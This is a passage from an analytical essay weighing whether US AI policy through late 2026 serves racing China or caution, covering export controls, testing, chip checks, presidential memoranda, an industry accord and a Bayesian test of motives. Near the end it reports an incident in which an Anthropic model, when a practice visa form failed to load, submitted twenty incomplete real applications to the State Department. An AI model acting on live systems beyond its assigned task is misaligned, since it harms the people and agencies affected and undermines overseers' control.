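| Strengthen enforcement of compute export controls | 55.3 | 44.0 | 51.5 |
| Plug loopholes in chipmaking-equipment controls | 45.0 | 33.6 | 42.1 |

Two recommendations about testing models are classified under different subjects, national security and industrial policy. A high score for national security doesn't mean that a policy serves racing, because the definition of national security includes protecting power grids and hospitals from attack as well as keeping the US ahead in the AI race.

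The method's biggest weakness is that it detects which topics a law covers but not what the law does about them. Carvão and colleagues warn that the scores don't distinguish between promoting something, restricting it and exempting it. In their results, the regulation that lists controlled chips scored 44 on the export-controls topic, while an exception that let companies export some advanced chips without a licence scored 57. The list of controlled chips also scored higher on industrial policy than on national security, perhaps because it consists mostly of technical specifications.

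Some of the detailed scores also look wrong. The AI Overwatch Act, the Remote Access Security Act and a control on model weights have identical published scores on all six national-security topics. Those scores add up to the reported total for the model-weight control but not for either act, so somebody may have copied a row by mistake.

A policy's score can also depend on which AI model scores it. The team asked several commercial models to score the AI section of the 2026 defence act using the same definitions. For safety and security, Grok 4.1 Thinking gave it 19 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 55.

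A careful human reader would avoid most of these mistakes, but wording can mislead people too. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The treaty didn't forbid the missiles the Soviet Union then developed, which entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. No agreed ban covered them until 1979.

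The new rule on remote access to AI chips might have a similar gap. A Chinese company might be able to stay under the rule's limit by renting a little computing power from each of many unconnected data centres.

Text scoring is most useful as a first search. Someone with 883 documents can use it to find the ones that discuss export controls, and then read those to see whether they tighten or loosen the controls.

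### What it changes

The fourth method compares the world with a policy to the same world without it. A policy leans towards racing if it speeds up American AI or widens the US lead, and towards caution if it strengthens safeguards or makes an agreement easier to reach and check. A policy that has effects of both kinds serves both aims.

This method can separate rules that have similar wording. Biden's reporting threshold and the remote-access rule both set a limit on computing power, so a text search would probably group them together, but they slow different countries' labs.

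It can also override a measure's appearance. A system that shoots down incoming missiles looks defensive and would seem to pass Jervis's test, because it can't enter enemy territory. Stix and Maas recall that scientists who opposed such systems in the 1950s and 1960s changed how officials thought about nuclear deterrence. Opponents worried that a country with a good missile shield could strike first and survive the response. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict these systems in 1972.

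A policy that only produces information is much harder to classify by its effects, because it has almost none until someone reacts to the information. CAISI's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't change the gap, and officials could use it to justify either longer safety tests or tighter export controls.

Many effects also depend on how China responds and can remain unclear for years, so classifying a new policy by its effects means relying on a forecast. People who already like the policy will probably forecast better effects.

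### How it performs in different futures

The fifth method admits that uncertainty. It asks how a policy would turn out in several possible futures.

AI Futures uses four plans for this, labelled A to D. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) gives a similar list, ordered by how much political will each plan needs, and estimates how much time each would allow for safety work. It also includes a fifth plan, E, which needs even less political will than D. The next table combines Greenblatt's time estimates with Marsh's descriptions.

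| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A: agreement | The US and China slow down, and each can check on the other | 10 years |
| B: government-led lead | The US government builds a lead and spends it on safety | 1–3 years |
| C: company-led slowdown | A leading company that is somewhat worried about safety uses its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D: open race | The leading company isn't worried, though a few of its employees are | A small team with limited compute |

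Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest and also the least likely, while Plans C and D are the most likely. In July 2026 AI Futures published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures recommends this scenario but doesn't predict that it will happen.

Some measures reduce the risk of catastrophe under one plan and increase it under another. Marsh calls not knowing which effect will be larger "sign-uncertainty". Chip export controls, for example, help Plan B but hinder Plan A. Another example is preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres, which might give the US a lead to bargain with, but might also ruin the chance of a deal or provoke China to attack first. Marsh also has doubts about a single national AI project, which could end the race between American companies but would concentrate power and might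 be badly run.

A measure can even reduce the risk under every plan and still increase the overall risk, because it also changes which plan the world ends up with. The overall risk is

(chance of Plan A × risk under A) + (chance of Plan B × risk under B) + …

Suppose only Plan A and Plan B are possible, each with a 50 percent chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent under A and 30 percent under B. The overall risk is 20 percent. A new policy reduces the risk to 9 percent under A and 27 percent under B, but it also makes racing more attractive, so the chance of Plan A falls to 35 percent. The overall risk rises to 20.7 percent.

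This method works best for a measure like Marsh's chip registry. He expects measures that keep a deal possible to do little harm under any of the four plans, and they make Plan A more likely. Someone unsure which future is coming can still support the registry, although they will value it less if they consider Plan A hopeless.

The method is much less useful when the policy is testing whether models can help make biological weapons. The four plans differ in who controls the development of very powerful AI and how fast it goes. A terrorist could misuse an existing model under any of them, so knowing which plan the world is following does little to help us judge whether the tests are worthwhile.

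### Applying all five methods

The next table applies the five methods to the four measures. The sharpest disagreement is in the last column. The text column uses the scores above, and the last three columns involve a fair amount of judgment.

| Measure | Declared aim | Supporters | Text | Likely effects | Futures | Where the methods disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting labs from spies | Mostly racing | Both camps | National security | Both: protects the lead and guards against misuse by thieves | Changes sign, because it also hides what labs are doing | Effects look good for both aims, but secrecy is dangerous in some futures |
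| Government testing | Both | Both camps, though some racers object | National security or industrial policy | Caution, if someone acts on the results | Probably helps a little in most | The text suggests competition or security, the effects suggest caution |
| Chip location checks | Mostly racing | Both camps | National security | A wider lead, and an easier agreement if China can check the records too | Helps under B, and under A if the records are complete | Officials talk about beating China, but the largest benefit may come from a deal with China |
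| Compute controls | Racing | Both camps, with opponents in both | National security | A wider lead, with an unclear effect on agreement | Changes sign: helps under B, hurts under A | Both camps support them, but they may help only one plan |

The supporters column is nearly the same in every row, partly because all four measures were included for having support from both camps. It is therefore the least useful column for telling them apart.

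The declared aims and the text also mostly support the same classification, but this shouldn't add much confidence. Officials write the text and explain it to the public, so the two columns rely on much the same evidence.

The last two methods distinguish the measures best, but they need the most guesswork. The best method depends on the question. Declared aims and supporters are good evidence of whether a bill can pass and who will defend it later. Someone deciding whether the bill is a good idea needs to estimate its effects and check whether those estimates hold in more than one future.

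### When the details matter more than the type of measure

Several cells in the table depend on a condition, usually a design detail. The details that matter most are who sees the results, whether anyone has to act on them, and whether the rule applies domestically.

The classification of government testing can change with who sees the results, what a bad result triggers, and which models are tested. A private warning leaves the release decision to the lab, and publishing it adds pressure from customers and courts. If a bad result automatically delays the release, the lab gives up some freedom of action to prevent harm, which is caution whatever officials call it. If the government tests only Chinese models, American labs give up nothing, and the tests mainly show how far ahead the American labs are.

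Two very different policies could use the same technology, a timed signal that a chip answers to verify its location. The Chip Security Act would help the US enforce a chip export ban against China. A registry that also covered American data centres and let China check the records would give up some US secrecy to make an agreement possible. The registry has more in common with Biden's reporting rule than with the Chip Security Act.

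How to classify a lab security policy depends mostly on who outside the lab can see its work. The same locks and isolated networks can protect a lab whether it reports its progress to Congress or to nobody.

With export controls, a lot depends on whether the US can relax them in return for checks on the chips that China buys.

Most of these changes also pass the test drawn from Jervis. A government that only wanted to win would resist publishing its labs' test results, letting a rival check its chip records, or selling that rival more chips.

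A policy's design doesn't always determine which aim it serves. Controls on chipmaking equipment restrict China however Congress drafts them, and no version would make an American lab more careful. A pause in training slows any lab that obeys it, whatever its other terms.

A policy's details also tend to be settled late. The Chip Security Act would leave many of them to the Commerce Department, so Congress may have to vote on the bill before anyone can say whether it will serve racing, caution or both.

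## Whether US policy as a whole can be called racing or cautious

People also argue about whether US policy as a whole amounts to racing China to powerful AI or proceeding with care. Since 2024, two presidents have issued several general documents on AI. The titles and opening paragraphs of these documents are much easier to classify than the orders in them.

### What the documents order

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which directed agencies both to use more AI and to guard against its dangers. It required the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, and it required intelligence officials to look harder for foreign threats to American AI. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

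President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan applies mainly to the government, not private companies. It includes a version of each of the four dual-purpose measures, though it only recommends exploring location checks on chips. It also directs agencies to consider whether a state's AI rules are too burdensome before giving that state AI-related funding.

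Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and tells agencies to give their staff the best frontier models "without delay". But it requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllable as able to be monitored and corrected. Agencies must write standard methods for testing AI and prioritize research on controllability. They must also offer "willing" companies security help, including threat intelligence, staff vetting and protection against distillation.

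One clause uses "control" in a different sense, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This keeps a company from switching off a weapon during a war. It could also slow a developer trying to withdraw a model quickly after discovering a dangerous fault, unless officials approve the withdrawal in advance.

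Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that a coming update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons could radically change how the US uses AI in war.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both descriptions are about how fast the government uses AI, which is only partly a matter of racing. Much of the memorandum is meant to give soldiers and analysts models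 that the public already has, which doesn't make the next model arrive any sooner.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
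- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

All four commitments are about preventing harm, and none mentions China. They also cover loss of control more directly than the June order on testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord also doesn't commit companies to stop training if an auditor finds something alarming. According to the text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

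Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. He said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", protect Americans' interests and improve their lives, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter took effect at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

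The force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last covers much of what cautious people worry about. The force's own report to Trump must cover the risks of AI and standards for advanced models, but also the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

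Democrats doubt that the force will accomplish much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity.

### What survived the change of president

The next table compares the two administrations' policies up to late 2026.

| Measure | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
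| Protecting labs from spies | More intelligence work on threats to American AI | Security help for willing companies, and a Justice Department task force |
| Government testing | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a larger role for the NSA |
| Chip location checks | No requirement | Recommended for study in 2025, but still not required by law |
| Chip exports to China | Progressively tighter limits | H200 sales approved, then new limits on renting |
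| Reports on very large training runs | Compulsory | Dropped in January 2025 |
| Limits on national-security uses of AI | A list of banned uses | Rescinded, with a new policy ordered within 90 days |

Government testing and protection from spies survived best. Both are useful against China, and neither forces an American lab to do anything. The reporting requirements bound American labs, and Trump revoked them on his first day back in office. The bans on certain uses, which bound the government, lasted until June 2026, more than a year later.

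The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum explains the change differently, saying that Biden's version burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Reducing that dependence is a sensible aim for either camp, but it doesn't require abolishing a list of banned uses, so it explains only part of what Trump did.

### The argument that the US is racing

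The administration's own words are the most obvious evidence for this view. The fact sheet lists Trump's AI measures under the heading "Driving American AI Dominance". At the 2025 Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Abiri quotes him alongside OpenAI's warning to the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

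Abiri argues that such talk has become policy, because governments and companies now use it to remove safety rules. He thinks the policy makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation a lot, and going faster without safeguards makes the country more secure. He rejects all three. Against the second, he says companies report that well-designed rules speed up their work, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.

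Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns pollution, so it is weak evidence about rules for frontier AI. In any case, these objections are about whether racing works, and a government can be racing even if its assumptions are false.

His explanation of why the policy persists makes it harder to classify as racing. He says technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. If officials remove rules mainly because companies want them gone, the motive is commercial, and officials talk about China to justify the policy to the public.

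### The argument that it isn't racing consistently

Rendall and colleagues point to the repeated loosening of chip controls, including the H200 sales. They also see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race.

Another of their examples concerns federal staff. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. Rendall and colleagues say this meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI, including those who worked on AI safety. Both a government determined to win a race and a cautious one would want to keep those people.

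Their argument about chips has since weakened. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the renting of American chips to Chinese companies, which is what a racing government would do if racing includes slowing the rival. They could fairly answer that US policy has reversed too often to be consistent. But a government that wants to win can still be inconsistent, because officials who share that aim can disagree about whether chip sales serve it.

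### The argument that it is two policies

On this view, asking what "the US" is doing makes no sense, because different offices have different goals. The office that tests models works on weapons risks, while the Pentagon wants the newest models quickly. The Justice Department has its own task force, which the law firm Bracewell describes as the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The Super Intelligence Force's leaders come from intelligence, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

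The agencies are less clearly divided than this suggests. The Commerce Department approved the H200 sales, restricted renting and runs the testing office. The June memorandum, which Trump signed, covers both speed and control. Trump himself also rejected the first draft of the order on testing, so no agency made the most important decision. It seems more accurate to attribute several aims to the administration as a whole than a single aim to each agency.

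The argument works much better for the division between Washington and the states. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for California, where several of the leading labs are headquartered. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training and before release. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

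These recommendations, which aren't law yet, are clearly cautious because they would limit the speed and freedom of the leading American labs. The shutdown power might conflict with the federal rule against disabling a system the armed forces use, if the same model served both the public and the military.

Congress could move in a third direction. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that tackle global problems and wants stronger AI rules. The organisation says Trump strongly opposes slowing frontier AI or placing binding rules on it. Overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat might still need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

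### The argument that the labels are empty

A more radical objection is that neither "racing" nor "cautious" is a useful label. Most of the measures serve both aims, officials have mixed motives, and nobody can observe a motive directly. Classifying measures by their effects is also unreliable, because a restriction can delay the wrong people, as in Commey's model. Someone worried about catastrophe could skip the labels and ask whether each measure makes catastrophe less likely.

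That is good advice for judging a single measure, but the labels can also be used to predict what a government will do the next time safety would slow AI development. If these predictions are no better than guesses, the labels are uninformative and the sceptics are right. We can help settle this by looking at past choices that a racing government and a cautious one would have made differently.

### A test with likelihoods

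The test compares how probable a choice would be under each explanation. All the probabilities in this test are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own. With two explanations, racing and caution, the rule is

new odds of racing = old odds × (probability of the choice if racing / probability of the choice if cautious).

Suppose we start by assigning a 50 percent probability to racing as the government's main aim and 50 percent to caution. Either kind of government would probably protect its labs from spies, so we might give that measure a probability of 0.8 under both. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of racing stays at 50 percent. It would still be 50 percent after a hundred such measures, so a long list of dual-purpose measures is almost no evidence of which aim comes first.

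Now suppose the government makes a choice that has a probability of 0.7 if the government is racing and 0.2 if it is cautious. The ratio of these probabilities is 3.5, and the probability that the government is racing rises to 78 percent.

Sometimes a choice is improbable under both explanations, as with the dismissal of federal AI staff. Suppose we initially assign a probability of 45 percent to racing, 45 percent to caution and 10 percent to some other aim, such as cutting costs. If the dismissals had a 10 percent chance under either racing or caution and an 80 percent chance under the other aim, the probability of the other aim rises to 47 percent. That makes it the most likely explanation, and we would have missed it if we had considered only racing and caution.

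The most plausible third aim for AI policy as a whole is commerce, meaning that the government mostly does what earns the most money for American companies or for itself.

### Five choices where the aims conflict

The June order gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model, down from 90 in the draft that Trump rejected to protect the lead over China. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as disliking "certain aspects" of that draft, but he didn't say that the 90 days were one of them. A cautious government would probably have kept the longer period, especially since Anthropic had just voluntarily delayed Mythos to share it with 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence. A racing government would prefer 30 days, but so would companies that want to start selling. Trump's stated reason slightly favours racing, but it is weak evidence because American politicians give the same reason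 for nearly all their AI policies.

The June order rules out licensing, the accord is voluntary, and companies can choose whether to join the security partnerships. This is weaker evidence against caution than it looks, because Biden's testing was voluntary too, and a president who wants binding rules may need Congress to pass them. But the administration is willing to pressure companies, since it threatens to end the contracts of those that don't follow its military AI policy. It has used that pressure to keep AI available to the armed forces, and much less to make labs prove that their models are safe.

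Approving H200 chip sales to China gave up some of the American lead in computing power, which fits poorly with the goal of keeping American models ahead. The published conditions were mostly about revenue, supply and third-party review, rather than the inspections or agreement a cautious government might seek in return. Commercial motives explain the sales best, though officials who think the race is about whose technology the world uses would call them racing.

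In September 2026, when several industry leaders were asking for a slower pace, Trump said that the US was "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. A cautious president could reasonably refuse to slow down alone, because China might catch up. But he would probably propose conditions for slowing down together, or at least say what danger would change his mind. No federal order prompted the labs' own pauses that summer. Refusing to slow down also suits companies that expect to earn a lot from the next model, so it is weak evidence of whether the motive is racing or commerce.

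The choice about mandatory incident reports is still open. It became urgent after an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August 2026 (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but it found the real one when the copy failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process.

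The Hindustan Times reports that the force's charter proposes examining whether to make reporting a legal duty. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the force's chairman, as saying that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but that the government is "not holding people back" from developing AI. Considering a duty commits the government to little, so it is only slight evidence of caution. A racing government might also want the reports, because some incidents will involve foreign hackers.

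A badly drafted reporting duty might not cover many incidents either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that California already requires incident reporting, but officials there decided that the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, whose rules don't require an independent investigation.

The next table turns these judgments into numbers.

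| Choice | Probability if racing | If cautious | If commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access period cut to 30 days | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Voluntary duties | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| H200 sales | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Refusal to slow down | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Considering mandatory reports | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If all three aims start out equally likely, multiplying the numbers in each column and comparing the products gives commerce a probability of 75 percent, racing 24 percent and caution about 1 percent.

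The 1 percent figure for caution greatly overstates the evidence against it. Multiplying treats the choices as independent, but one president's dislike of regulation could explain the short access period, the voluntary duties and the refusal to slow down. If we count those three as a single choice, using only the numbers for the refusal to slow down, caution still rises only to 5 percent, with racing at 25 percent and commerce at 70 percent. Anyone who calls the administration's policy cautious has to explain why it so rarely accepts a loss of speed when it has the choice.

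The split between racing and commerce is much less certain, because it depends almost entirely on the chip sales. If winning means getting the world to use American technology, the probability of the sales under racing might be 0.6 instead of 0.2. Racing would then be at 49 percent and commerce at 51.

### Choosing the cases can decide the answer

Whoever runs this test picks which choices to include, and that can greatly affect the result. The next table keeps the same probabilities and changes only the list of choices. The assumed probabilities for the November rule on renting chips are 0.7 if the government is racing, 0.5 if it is cautious and 0.2 if it is commercial.

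| Choices counted | Racing | Caution | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| All except the H200 sales | 51% | 3% | 46% |
| All five, plus the November rule | 52% | 1% | 47% |

A defender of the administration could go further and choose a completely different list, such as the accord, the new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the October guidance on AI agents that break their controls. If each item had a probability of 0.8 under caution and 0.4 under racing, and those were the only two explanations, the probability of racing would fall from 50 percent to 11 percent.

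One could object that these three measures don't deserve such different probabilities. All of them are voluntary and slow the labs only a little, so a racing government could easily adopt them too. That is a fair objection to this particular list, but it shifts the argument from which cases to choose to which probabilities to assign, and people can be just as biased in assigning probabilities.

A better reply is to set the rule for choosing cases before looking at the results. For example, we could count every federal decision since January 2025 for which officials had a written alternative that was either slower and safer or faster and riskier. The 90-day draft and the Biden reporting rule that Trump revoked both meet that standard. The accord would count only if someone could show that the signers had rejected a specific stricter or looser version. People who disagree about US policy could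 also each nominate half of the cases and write down their probabilities before seeing anyone else's.

A decision that hasn't been made yet is also useful. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report to Trump in early 2027. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of recommending compulsory incident reports with real penalties if the administration is cautious, and a 30 percent chance if the administration is racing. A starting probability of 50 percent that the administration is racing would fall to 27 percent if the force recommended the reports and rise to 78 percent if it didn't. The recommendation would be weaker evidence of caution if it came with the limits on legal liability that officials proposed in November, because labs would get protection from lawsuits in return for giving up some secrecy.
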